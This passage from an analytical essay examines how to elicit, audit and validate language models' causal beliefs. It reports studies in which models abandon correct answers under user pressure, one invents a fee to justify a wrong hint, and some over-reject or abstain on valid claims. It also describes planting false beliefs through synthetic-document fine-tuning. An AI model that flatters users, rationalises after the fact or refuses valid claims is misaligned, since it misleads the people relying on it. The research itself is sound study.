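| The decision maker has no doubt about how variables respond (Halpern and Piermont). | Doubtful, since answers about the same arrow often vary. |
| The implied effects form no cycle (Halpern and Piermont). | Answers to pair questions sometimes break this. Choices remain untested. |

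Richens and Everitt expect that their first assumption could be dropped. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a paper titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, which suggests that someone has since done so. The requirement of good performance is the larger obstacle, because being competent at many familiar tasks is much weaker than doing well under every change to every variable. The theorem therefore doesn't show that today's language models have learned a causal model of the world. Even if one had, the theorem only guarantees that an observer could reconstruct the causal model from its decisions, and the language model might still draw a different graph when asked.

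Halpern and Piermont's theory also covers only single decisions, while an agent running a diet programme would make a sequence of them. A model that assigns 60% probability to a causal arrow violates the axiom about doubt, unless the auditor treats "which mechanism operates here" as another background variable. The axiom about setting a variable to its current value is easy to test, for example by checking whether a model will pay to make someone who already exercises do so.

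### When a belief doesn't reach the action

A language model can act against a causal belief it has stated. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b navigate a simple grid-world maze with a locked door and a key. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a certain direction and still chose to move that way. The researchers present these cases as illustrations and don't claim that such failures are common.

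The researchers also used probes to decode the model's beliefs from its activations, then estimated how much value the model lost by not taking the best action given those beliefs. This belief-action gap fell from 0.47 when the model had to act at once to 0.27 after it reasoned, even though the probes located the model's position less precisely after reasoning. But the researchers had to infer the model's preferences from its actions, and the inferred preferences predicted only 29% of new actions before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. They also fitted the preferences separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be on the same scale.

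Changing a belief inside the model tests more directly whether the belief drives the decision. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes replacing the belief encoded in a model's activations and checking whether its recommendation changed when it should. One fine-tuned model's recommendations followed the new belief with a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Another scored 0.52, barely better than chance, although a belief could also be decoded from its activations.

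## What lets an outsider audit the answers, and do they survive a challenge?

To run the tests described so far, an outsider needs the audit record, which is the stored prompts, answers, settings and rules that let someone else retrace the conclusion. A finished graph isn't enough because it doesn't show, for example, whether the model's answers contradicted each other when a question was reworded.

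| What to store | Why a reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
| Every prompt, word for word, with the order of the options | Qwen2.5-7B's score on the same stories ranged from 11% to 99% depending on the answer format. |
| The exact model version and the date of each call | GPT-5.4 apparently answered some unchanged prompts differently from one batch to the next. |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each word) | Ten identical answers mean little if the settings left no room for variation. |
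| Every raw answer, including refusals, unreadable replies and retries | Rescaling probabilities to add up to 100% can hide a contradiction. |
| A definition of each variable, with the population and the period | "Diet" can mean what people eat or a slimming plan, and the two may have different effects. |
| The rule that turns answers into arrows, and the arrows it discarded | Breadth-first expansion silently drops any arrow that would close a cycle. |

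Running the rule again on the stored answers should give exactly the same graph. Asking the model again may give a different one, and no one can do so once the provider withdraws that version, so the stored answers may be the only evidence left.

### Tracing one arrow

Suppose someone publishes a graph with an arrow from diet to weight loss, labelled "75% support". A reviewer looks up the arrow in the record and finds ten calls to the model. In each call, the model had to choose between "diet affects weight loss", "weight loss affects diet" and "neither". Half the prompts listed "diet affects weight loss" first, and half listed it last.

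| Position of "diet affects weight loss" | Chose it | Chose the reverse | Chose "neither" | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The program draws an arrow when more than 60% of the answers favour it. Six of the eight usable answers do, which gives the published 75%. If the program had counted the two refusals, the share would have been exactly 60% and there would be no arrow. The reviewer would then read those refusals. "I can't give medical advice" is no evidence about the model's belief, but "that depends on what else changes" may be a reasonable answer that the options didn't allow.

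A bigger problem in the table is that the model chose the arrow every time it came at the top and only once when it came at the bottom, so these answers may reflect a preference for the top option more than a belief about diet. With ten calls this could still be chance, but the reviewer now knows to test whether the order of the options affects the answers, which would not have been clear from the label "75% support".

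### Testing each link with another question

*Causal-Audit* (Lan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-stage system that produces a traceable graph for a single question, such as whether more exercise makes weight loss more or less likely.

1. The model extracts the cause, the outcome and any negation from the question.
2. Starting from exercise, the model proposes up to three effects of each variable and marks each effect as an increase or a decrease. It then ranks the new variables by how promising they look as routes to weight loss, and the program expands the best two, up to four steps out. If the search ends near the target, for instance at "body fat", the model judges whether a direct link to weight loss is plausible. Lan and colleagues call such a link a bridge.
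3. The program collects the paths from exercise to weight loss, drops any that contradict the premise, and has the model check each arrow on the rest.
4. The program combines the surviving paths into an answer.

The third-stage check is meant to be counterfactual, and the method section describes removing or reversing the cause to see whether the effect changes. But the printed prompt is about whether B tends to rise or fall "if we actively increase A", which concerns the result of an intervention rather than what would have happened if the past had been different. The prompt also allows only true or false as an answer, while the formula requires a score between 0 and 1 for each arrow.

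The program multiplies the scores along a path and drops the path if the product is below 0.6. Five arrows with a score of 0.9 each give 0.59, so a long path can fail although the model was fairly sure of every step. The sign of a path is the product of its signs. Suppose exercise raises calories burned, which raises weight loss, with scores of 0.9 and 0.9. This path counts 0.81 in favour of "more". Suppose exercise also raises appetite, appetite raises calorie intake, and calorie intake lowers weight loss, with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. That path counts 0.65 in favour of "less". Bridges reduce a path's weight further. With W⁺ and W⁻ as the totals for each side, the confidence is

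|W⁺ − W⁻| / (W⁺ + W⁻) × log(1 + number of paths),

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Here it is about 0.12. When the confidence doesn't exceed a threshold, the model reads the paths and gives its own answer, which overrides the graph if they disagree.

The scores measure how sure the model is that each link exists, not how large its effect is. A slight increase in appetite can therefore nearly cancel a large increase in calories burned.

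### Right answers from strange arrows

Lan and colleagues tested three small models on questions with two possible answers, "more" and "less". The table shows the percentage correct when the model answered directly and when it used Causal-Audit.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnoses | 66.0 → 67.0 | 43.5 → 74.5 | 42.5 → 81.5 |
| Scientific processes | 56.1 → 67.9 | 31.1 → 65.1 | 44.3 → 60.4 |
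| Causal claims from the web | 68.0 → 79.0 | 72.0 → 87.0 | 66.0 → 79.0 |

Causal-Audit also beat three ways of prompting for step-by-step reasoning in every combination. But these results are the best of several attempts, and some of the baselines are suspiciously poor. Mistral answered only 31.1% of the questions about scientific processes correctly, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Reversing all its answers would have given a score of 68.9%, higher than Causal-Audit's. Something other than ignorance, perhaps a misread question format, must have caused such a low score.

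Llama's 67.9% is also the best result from 12 settings, apparently tried on the same questions. But even the worst setting scored 62.3%, so some of the gain over direct answers is probably real. Lan and colleagues report no run without the arrow check, so it is unclear whether the audit contributed anything.

The medical questions test beliefs about association rather than causation. The correct answer is "more" when a disease is more common among patients with a given sign than among those without it, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that these labels rest on association. In their worked example, a patient has noticed no fatigue, aches or change in well-being, and the question is how this affects the probability of Chagas disease, a parasitic infection. The correct answer is "less". In one of the two paths that support this answer, the absence of symptoms worsens the patient's overall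 health, and better health makes Chagas disease more likely. The other path includes an arrow from a higher probability of infection to a lower probability of Chagas disease. These arrows passed the check with scores of roughly 0.9 to 1, and the paths led to the right answer because the errors in sign cancelled out.

This is a good reason to keep the trace, because the final answer alone would have looked fine. It also counts against letting the same model propose and approve the arrows. The published trace is incomplete too. Lan and colleagues give a final confidence of 0.85 but not the weights used to calculate it, and with equal weights the formula gives 0.46. When the program can't extract an answer from a reply, even with a second prompt, it records "more", and only the raw replies would show how often that happened.

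### Leaving the model only the claims

In *Csql*, Mahadevan (2026) gives the language model a smaller role. His earlier system, Democritus, uses a model to expand an article into related topics and causal claims, which it arranges in many small scored graphs. Ordinary code then tidies the wording of each variable, merges identical claims, adds up their scores and stores the result in a database that anyone can search with SQL, the standard query language. The same small graphs always produce the same database.

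A separate support table links every merged arrow to the small graphs and documents it came from, so a reviewer can trace an arrow with one query instead of the several steps needed in the diet example. For a newspaper article on how human ancestors came to walk upright, the database had 65 arrows and 717 rows of support. The strongest arrow, from walking upright to metabolic efficiency, appeared in 15 small graphs.

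All 15 came from one article and one pipeline, so they are more like 15 answers from one model than 15 independent sources. Democritus also adds claims that aren't in the article, so the support table can point a reviewer to a document that doesn't contain the claim. The code merges only wordings that match after tidying, so three arrows from walking upright to slightly different descriptions of energy efficiency stayed separate, which divides their support.

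Fixed code can also be wrong, but a reader can find the mistake. Csql simulates an intervention on a variable by deleting the arrows that leave it, whereas the standard operation, do(X), deletes the arrows that enter it. For example, do(diet) deletes exercise → diet and keeps diet → weight loss, but Csql's version would delete diet → weight loss. Its result is useful for seeing which claims depend on a variable, but it doesn't show what an intervention would do.

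### From a label to a statement that can be checked

A model's answer can itself contain more or less for a reviewer to check. Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, defines three output stages. In the diet example, they might look like this:

- **Direct:** a label and a short reason. "Valid. People who eat well lose more weight."
- **Structured:** the model also names the variables and their roles, sketches the graph and states its assumptions. "Exercise affects both diet and weight loss. I assume that the comparison is between people with the same exercise habits."
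- **Audit-ready:** the model adds what evidence would change the label, what must stay the same under the intervention, and a final label. "If the dieters had also taken up running, I would change my answer to 'flawed'."

The direct answer gives a reviewer almost nothing to test. The structured answer includes a claim about exercise that the reviewer can compare with the model's separate answers. The audit-ready answer includes a prediction about the model, which the reviewer can test by supplying the evidence in a new conversation and checking whether the label changes.

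Chang has a second model judge each response without the answer key. The judge checks that all required fields are present, that they don't contradict one another, and that the label follows from the reasoning. If a user has been pressing for a particular answer, the judge also checks that the model didn't simply adopt it. After a first failure, the model tries again with a more sceptical system prompt and the structured format. After a third failure, it must use the audit-ready format. The model gets at most five attempts.

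Chang's plots show better results on causal questions with this procedure, but he doesn't separate the effects of the format, the sceptical prompt and the judge's feedback. He acknowledges that a model passes if its reasoning is consistent, even when that reasoning is wrong.

### Rejecting good claims and accepting bad ones

A model can avoid accepting bad causal claims by rejecting almost everything, so Chang scores valid and invalid claims separately. His simplest questions ask whether an association is causal. All five models rejected at least 96% of the invalid claims. GPT-4-Turbo also accepted every valid claim, and GPT-5.2 accepted 90%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted only 60% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 40%. Haiku denied that striking a match caused it to light because oxygen and the absence of wind were also necessary. A model that applied this standard when asked for a causal graph would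 leave out nearly every arrow, even if it expected a match to light when struck.

On harder questions about what would have happened otherwise, GPT-5.2 rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, compared with 75% for GPT-4-Turbo. GPT-5.2 also answered "conditional" 92% of the time. If both figures come from the same run, it accepted at most 8 claims in 100, so its low rejection rate reflects abstention more than a readiness to accept bad claims. It is debatable whether abstaining was wrong. In one story, Alice presses a button and a light turns on, and the correct label for "without the press, the light would have stayed off" is "conditional". In another, Bob presses a button and a machine beeps, and Chang treats "conditional" as a failure.

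### When is a change of answer sycophantic?

A model is sycophantic when it changes its answer to suit a user or critic who has given no good reason. If a critic points out that the dieters also took up running, it makes sense for the model to withdraw its claim about diet. If the critic says only "I suspect your answer may not be accurate", that gives no evidence about diet, so it shouldn't change a settled belief much. Tree-Query's counter-arguments fall between these cases, because they may cite studies that the model can't check.

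Chang tested approval-seeking and doubt on 304 questions about interventions. In one version, the user called the flawed conclusion obvious and said colleagues agreed. Chang attributes many reversals to this social pressure in the summary, but the detailed results show almost no effect on most models. In the other version, the user responded to every answer, right or wrong, with the suspicion quoted above and asked the model to rethink.

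| Model | Correct at first | Correct after the doubt | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8% | 84.5% | 12.7% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 98.0% | 61.5% | 37.9% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.7% | 27.3% | 75.2% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 81.6% | 20.7% | 75.8% | 5.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.8% | 87.2% | 20.7% | 100% |

A model that reconsiders its answers should change wrong ones more often than right ones. GPT-5.2 did so by a wide margin, with about 37 wrong answers to correct. Sonnet corrected all of its wrong answers, but this is weak evidence that it reconsidered, because it had only about ten and also abandoned three quarters of its right answers. An auditor who recorded only one round of answers would conclude that Sonnet's causal beliefs were mostly true if it was the first round and mostly false if it was the second.

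### A judge that cannot see the answer

In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) study criticism in more detail. Their judge also works without the answer key, and scores a model's reasoning on whether the conclusion follows, whether evidence supports each claim, whether the model considered alternatives, and whether the evidence is of the right causal kind. For example, if the question is what a diet programme would do, evidence that dieters tend to be thinner would fail the last test. When the score is too low, the judge writes a critique and the model tries again.

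Such a judge can catch answers that contradict the model's own derivation. In one arithmetic problem, Llama 3.3 70B worked out 20 + 25 = 45 but answered 50 because the user had suggested it. The judge pointed out the contradiction, and the model returned to 45. Across 500 such problems, wrong hints cut six models' accuracy by 4.0 to 8.8 percentage points, and a firm critique restored 2.6 to 6.4 points.

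Models abandoned 30.1% of their right answers to causal questions after criticism, compared with 2.1% in mathematics. Chang and Geng conclude that models become more sycophantic as reasoning gets harder. But before anyone added a hint, the models answered more than 90% of the mathematics problems correctly and only 33% to 52% of the causal ones, which is roughly what guessing would give. Some of the abandoned answers were presumably lucky guesses, which a model would probably give up more easily. The comparison would be fairer if it included only questions that each model had answered correctly several times in a row.

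The causal figures also depend on which model judges the answers. Chang and Geng had two judges assess identical responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned 17.1% of its right answers with GPT-4o as the judge and 33.3% with GPT-5.2. These rates could not have changed with the judge if a fixed answer key had determined which answers were right. An audit record therefore also has to include the judge's model version, prompts and verdicts.

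### The tone of the criticism

To isolate the effect of tone, Chang and Geng changed only the critique's opening, from collaborative to stern. They combined the results for five models on 226 causal cases per tone.

| Tone | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 100 of 518 | 154 of 612 | 54 |
| Authoritative | 149 of 518 | 188 of 612 | 39 |

The authoritative tone made models change more of both their right and wrong answers, and the additional right answers lost outnumbered the additional wrong answers corrected by 15. Criticism in that tone still helped on balance. The clearest harm was to GPT-3.5, whose rate of abandoning right answers rose by 14.8 percentage points, while it corrected no more of its wrong ones. GPT-4o hardly responded to tone.

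In mathematics the pattern was reversed, with 88 right answers lost after polite criticism and 32 after authoritative criticism. Chang and Geng suggest that a firm critic makes the model more likely to ignore a wrong hint, but one of their transcripts suggests a simpler explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had correctly calculated that a house cost $9,500 more than the budget. The polite critic asked whether the hint of $11,403 meant that Sonnet had missed a setup fee, and Sonnet then invented one. This critic had repeated the wrong answer and offered a way to justify it, so its politeness may not have mattered.

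### Fifty-one cases that nothing corrected

Even when the judge detected a causal error, the models left it uncorrected about half the time, partly because the judge often misidentified the type of error. Its diagnoses of confounding were right 86% of the time, but only 33% of its diagnoses of selection bias and 15% of those of feedback loops were right, so a model that tried to follow one of the latter would often have fixed the wrong problem.

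All five models failed on 51 of the 1,000 causal cases under every form of criticism. Chang and Geng attribute these failures to coherent but biased reasoning, which a judge that checks only coherence cannot correct, but not all the cases fit that explanation. Eight contain no reasoning to check, usually just the word "valid". In at least two, the model reached the right verdict and failed only because it didn't name the confounder. In others, the model cited historical trends to support a claim that a randomised trial had already established, which is poor reasoning but doesn't necessarily make the conclusion false.

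An answer can be consistent and still wrong, however many of the 51 cases fit the description. A model that believes exercise has no effect on diet can attribute the whole 48-point gap in the invented town to diet without contradicting itself. Only information about exercise from outside the answer would expose the error.

### Stated reasons and actual causes

A model may also choose its label first and write the reasons afterwards. Chang cites experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which models given a biased prompt produced plausible justifications for wrong answers. Retries make this harder to rule out. If a model answers "valid" but its sketch shows an unblocked confounder, it can satisfy the judge by either changing the label or deleting the confounder from the sketch. If the record keeps only the final attempt, a reviewer can't tell whether the reasoning was rewritten to fit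 the label.

Reviewers can test whether a stated reason affects the model's answer by changing the reason. For example, a stored answer might label the effect of diet on weight loss "valid" because the people compared have the same exercise habits. Reviewers could edit that sentence so that the dieters exercise far more, then have the model complete the answer from there. If the model still outputs "valid" as often as before, the sentence about exercise probably didn't lead to that label. None of the audits described here includes such a test, so even a complete record shows only how the answers became an arrow from diet to weight loss, not whether the model's stated reasons produced any of those answers.

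## How can elicited beliefs be checked against the world?

An outsider can use a complete audit record to retrace how a model's answers became a graph, but the graph may still be wrong. Suppose it has no arrow between diet and weight loss, and clinical trials find that diets work. Either the model holds a false belief, or it holds a true one that the questions failed to elicit. Comparing the graph with the trial results doesn't show which, so an auditor has to check separately whether the stated belief is true and whether it matches what the model believes. For the second check, the auditor needs a case where they know the right answer in advance.

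### Published graphs

Researchers usually check a model's causal beliefs against a published reference graph. Any good reference graph includes an arrow from smoking to lung cancer, so the comparison will reveal the mistake if a model leaves it out. But reference graphs record expert opinion, so a mismatch shows only that the model and the experts disagree.

Experts also disagree with each other, even within one benchmark. In the small Cancer graph, pollution and smoking affect lung cancer, which affects X-ray results and breathlessness. Smoking can cause breathlessness in this graph only by causing lung cancer. In the Asia graph, smoking can also cause breathlessness through bronchitis. The Cancer graph omits bronchitis, so a respondent who knew about that route should draw an arrow directly from smoking to breathlessness, and would lose a point for a true claim. Babakov and colleagues,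 whose CausalGraphBench includes both graphs, describe the Cancer scenario as hypothetical.

They started with 163 graphs and kept the 35 whose structure they could recover, often by reading the arrows off a printed diagram. They lacked expertise in most of the subjects, so they had GPT-4o read the available papers and write the descriptions of the variables. The tested models, including GPT-4o, then received those descriptions, which may contain hints about the arrows.

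### Independences in data

Observational data can refute a model's graph without an expert's graph for comparison. Suppose a model leaves out the arrow from diet to weight loss, so that its graph implies the two are independent among people with the same exercise habits. In the original invented town, a survey of 200 residents would probably detect the 30-point gap that refutes this. If the gap were 3 points, an equally clear result would take about 20,000 residents, so a graph that a small survey fails to refute may not have been seriously tested.

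These tests are good at catching missing arrows, but they provide evidence against an extra arrow only if we assume faithfulness. This is a problem because pair questions tend to produce extra arrows.

A failed test doesn't prove that the missing arrow belongs in the graph either. A latent confounder such as income could produce the same result, and so could a survey of only the people who had lost weight.

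### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so no confounder can influence the assignment. A trial can therefore refute a claim that diet has no effect, or that it adds 30 points. But it measures only the total effect of one version of the treatment in one population. A trial of exercise in the invented town would measure an effect of 48 points without showing how much of it comes through diet. To isolate the direct effect of 30 points, the researchers would also have to control what everyone ate. If two paths cancel out, as they did in the town where dieters snacked more, a trial can show no effect even though the arrow exists.

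The most informative comparison so far of models' forecasts with trial results comes from economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the registered plans of studies, nearly all of them randomised, and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The models had no internet access, and each predicted only results that became public after its reported knowledge cutoff. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a cutoff of 30 April 2026, had 862 eligible questions from 21 papers.

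Vivalt measured errors in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome, so that trials about income could be compared with trials about school attendance. Astra's median error was 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for predicting the average effect found in the other papers. If people's weight changes had a standard deviation of 5 kg, an error of 0.053 SD would be about 270 grams. The next table shows the mean squared error, which penalises large misses more heavily, for all six models on the same 21 papers.

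| Forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.0400 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

Astra's squared error was 39% lower than that of the simple average. Some of the remaining error came from noise in the trials, which no forecaster could predict. Where Vivalt could subtract that noise, Astra's error was 55% lower. The models' stated uncertainty was also informative. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and the ranges from five of the six models contained it 75% to 83% of the time.

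The main worry is that some results leaked into the training data. Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had appeared earlier in talks, abstracts or the press, and asked the models to flag any result they recalled. They flagged none in the papers she kept but some in those she had excluded, so the question could detect leaks. When she removed the best-predicted papers, up to about half the sample, every model still beat the average.

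However, the sample is favourable to the models. Vivalt began with 14,103 questions, but only 1,459 matched a published result closely enough and passed the other checks. She also chose studies with detailed plans, and the models tended to do better when the plans were longer. The benchmarks in the table are simple rules, so they don't show how the models compare with an expert who has read the same plan.

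These forecasts also came from direct questions, not from an elicited graph. An auditor could also elicit a graph with the strength of each causal link, calculate the effect it implies, and compare that with the model's direct forecast and the trial result. If the direct forecasts were accurate and the graph's were not, the graph would probably be a poor record of the model's beliefs, so the trial would provide evidence about the elicitation as well as the beliefs.

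### Simulated people

A less direct method is to have the model simulate the participants. *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, and took the difference between the simulated groups as the predicted effect. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects, including for studies not yet public at the model's cutoff. An earlier working paper by Hewitt and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. But the predicted effects were systematically too large, which correlation doesn't measure, since doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged. The results are therefore better evidence that a model can rank effects than that it can estimate their size.

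Language models can simulate individual answers convincingly and still estimate treatment effects poorly. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, used three small models to simulate 59,508 participants in a climate experiment that covered 62 countries. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions did, but they missed the average effects by 8.7 to 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that best matched individual answers, most of the effect estimates got worse. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error on environmental action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

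The regressions had the advantage of being fitted to human data, and all three language models are far weaker than those Vivalt tested. The study still identifies a specific mistake, an exaggerated correlation between belief in climate change and action. The correlation was only 0.11 among real participants, but 0.39 among simulated ones with the plain prompt and up to 0.75 with another. A model that simulates people this way would probably overestimate how much changing people's minds changes their behaviour.

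### Knowing the answer already

When the results are already public, a model may score well from memory. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from well-known economics literature. The model's training data may have included those papers, or later articles that mention their findings, so this figure is weaker evidence than Vivalt's of how well a model could predict the results of a new experiment.

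In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were better at picking the cause in pairs of related variables than algorithms that worked from the data. The models needed only the names of the variables, such as altitude and temperature. Matej Zečević and colleagues replied in the same year that such models may be "causal parrots", which repeat causal facts stated in their training text without having any causal model of their own.

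Babakov and colleagues used two steps to test whether a model had memorised a graph. They named the graph's source and asked the model to list the variables. If the list was nearly complete, they then asked for the arrows. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 both reproduced the Cancer graph perfectly. For the Asia graph, both models listed all the variables but only four of the eight arrows. GPT-4o also listed nearly all the variables in the 37-variable Alarm graph, but its arrows were further from the truth than a graph with no arrows would have been.

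Memory seems to have mattered a great deal for small graphs. Llama 3.3 averaged 0.06 errors per true arrow on the two graphs it recognised and 0.99 on the rest, where a graph with no arrows would score 1. But the 0.06 comes from only two graphs, both about well-known facts of lung disease. If the model got Cancer right again, that average implies just one error on Asia, so the model did better when given the variable names than when asked to recall the graph. This suggests that it was also using what it knew about lungs.

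A model that only parrots its training text may still have beliefs. Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer were told so and have never examined the evidence, but it is still their belief. However, if a model is recalling what it has read, its accuracy on familiar variables is weak evidence of its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. A perfect score on smoking and cancer, for example, is little reason to trust the causal arrow the same model draws between two proteins that few papers mention together.

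### New words, same structure

Removing the words that trigger recall is one way to separate recall from reasoning. In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) took questions from CLadder, the benchmark that Ding and Zhang used, and replaced the variable names with symbols. "Smoking" became X₁ and "cancer" became X₂, while the probabilities and the right answer stayed the same. A model that worked only from the stated numbers should do equally well on both versions.

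On questions about interventions, the average score of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, and that of nine larger models fell from 64.2% to 57.5%. Guessing would score 50%. The small models lost the most on familiar topics, such as vaccines (21 points) and smoking (12 points), so familiar words had evidently helped.

Yu and Zhou conclude that the models show little evidence of structural causal reasoning without those words. Several problems weaken that conclusion:

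- The replacement sometimes changed the question. In one printed example, "freckles" became X₃ in the premises, but the new question was about the chance of X₂, which had been part of the phrase "drug treatment".
- The small models lost nothing on questions about plain observation, or on questions that already used made-up words. Yu and Zhou take this as evidence that the symbols didn't simply make everything harder. But the models were already close to guessing on both sets, so they had little accuracy to lose.
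- The models had to answer at once. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, lost only 3.2 points.

On two other benchmarks, the larger models' scores fell much further, from 91.6% to 62.0% and from 81.1% to 63.0%. The questions in these benchmarks give no probabilities and depend on everyday knowledge, and here Yu and Zhou replaced every noun. A person who is asked what would have happened if X₁ had touched X₂ can't use what they know about fire, however good their causal reasoning. These drops mostly show that replacing the nouns removed information needed to answer the questions.

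Caliper is useful for checking claims about a model's reasoning, but an auditor can't use it to elicit stored beliefs, because models have none about placeholders such as X₁ and X₂. If a model's score depends on the variable names, a good score on one subject is weak evidence that the model will do well on another.

### Running the model's own causal model

A language model can't recall the answers to freshly generated problems from memory. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) uses small artificial worlds of on-off variables, governed by hidden rules such as "Y is on when R is off". The model is given tables of what happened under several interventions and has to write a rule for every variable that has a cause. A program then runs those rules on interventions the model wasn't given and compares the results with those of the hidden rules. Differently worded rules that behave the same get the same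 credit.

Predicting the results of new interventions is a stricter test than comparing arrows. When the causal order was hidden, GPT-5.4 scored 0.891 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of its arrows that were right with the share of true arrows it found. Yet it identified every variable's direct causes correctly in only 28% of the problems, and its rules correctly predicted every new intervention in 29%. A single wrong arrow barely lowers F1 but can make the predictions for all the variables downstream wrong.

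Fitting the known data did not guarantee correct predictions either. GPT-5.4's rules reproduced all the tables it had been given in 63% of the problems, but fewer than half of those sets of rules also predicted the results of all the new interventions. Much of that failure was due to ambiguous evidence. After Batzoglou added enough tables to rule out the alternative rules he could find, every set of rules that fitted the tables also predicted all the new results. The remaining difficulty was finding rules that fitted the tables.

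The models inferred these rules from data in the prompt, so their scores measure how well they infer rules, not what they already believed. But an auditor could test beliefs in the same way, by eliciting a graph and its probabilities, storing them, and calculating what they imply for trials that haven't reported yet. For the invented town, the seven probabilities from the earlier example imply that exercise adds 48 percentage points to the share of people who lose weight. If a trial found an increase of 20 points, at least one of the arrows or numbers would be wrong for the people in the trial. If the trial had also recorded what participants ate, the auditor could see whether the error was in the effect of exercise on diet or in a later step.

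### Planting a belief and asking for it back

These comparisons don't directly show whether the questions recovered the model's beliefs. The most direct test is to train a false causal claim into the model, as suggested earlier for probes, and see whether structured queries return it. If they return the true claim instead, either the model didn't adopt the false claim or the queries failed to detect it, so researchers also need separate evidence that the training worked.

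The training method already exists and is called synthetic document fine-tuning. Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which a false claim is true, with supporting background and consequences. They then had a model generate 40,000 documents set in that world, including textbook passages and news articles, and trained on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. At least one of the false claims they used was causal, namely that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.

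They also tested whether models had adopted a claim without asking about it directly. In "causal implications" questions, they asked about a consequence of the claim. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450 °F, they asked about temperature safety rules in commercial bakeries. In other questions, they asked for a rough estimate that the claim would change, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its ovens. Trained models mostly answered in line with the false claims. These questions test whether a belief spreads to related subjects, but they don't elicit a causal graph. No published study appears to have planted causal claims and then tested whether structured queries recover the corresponding arrows in the graph.

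Such a study would need planted associations as well as planted effects. For example, some documents could claim that an invented food additive causes weight loss, and others that people who lose weight often use a different additive only because gyms sell it. The queries should return an arrow to weight loss from the first additive but not from the second. If they returned arrows for 18 of 20 planted effects but also for 12 of 20 planted associations, they would be detecting co-occurrence in the documents more than the model's causal beliefs. A planted chain, in which an additive improves sleep and better sleep leads to weight loss, would test whether the queries can distinguish direct from indirect causes.

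Training a separate model for every claim is expensive. With the tagged facts that Sutradhar and Roger used, researchers could instead change the planted claim by editing the prompt. But models abandoned the resulting beliefs more easily when challenged than those planted by training on one specific fact, so tagged facts would be a poor choice for testing how challenges affect elicitation.

Planting a claim in a model also doesn't quite establish what the model believes. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text containing it. If two structured queries gave different answers about such a claim, both answers might accurately reflect the model. Researchers should therefore start with plausible claims, which models treated as true more consistently.

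Planted beliefs may also be easier to find than natural ones. Forty thousand documents of about 500 tokens each total roughly 20 million tokens on a single subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that this kind of training biases a model's activations towards the planted subject, and that using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduces the bias. A procedure that misses planted beliefs would probably miss natural ones too, but even a procedure that finds them might miss a belief that the model picked up from a few scattered sentences.

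## What should be done when the answers are unreliable?

How to fix an unreliable answer depends on why it is unreliable. The easiest way to find out is to ask the model again, first with the same prompt, then with different wordings, and finally with one of the variables replaced by an unrelated word.

| Result of asking again whether diet affects weight loss | Likely failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
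| The same prompt gets seven "yes" answers and three "no". | Random variation | Ask more times, take the majority and keep the count. |
| One wording gets nearly all "yes", another nearly all "no". | Dependence on wording | Find the cause, such as the order of the options, and balance it. If the answers still differ, report both. |
| Every wording gets "no", but trials find an effect. | Stable error | Bring in evidence from outside the model. |
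| The answers look much the same with "umbrellas" in place of "diet". | No belief | Record "unknown". |

Voting helps only with random variation, because it finds the model's most common answer to a given prompt. If a prompt gets a "yes" 70% of the time, the majority of 11 independent answers will be "yes" 92% of the time. But if one wording gets a "yes" 90% of the time and another 20%, more votes only make the two conflicting majorities more certain. Pooling the wordings doesn't resolve the conflict, because the result depends on how many prompts of each kind the auditor included. Sycophancy is a form of dependence on wording, because the user's pressure is part of the prompt. Voting also can't correct a stable error, because the model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

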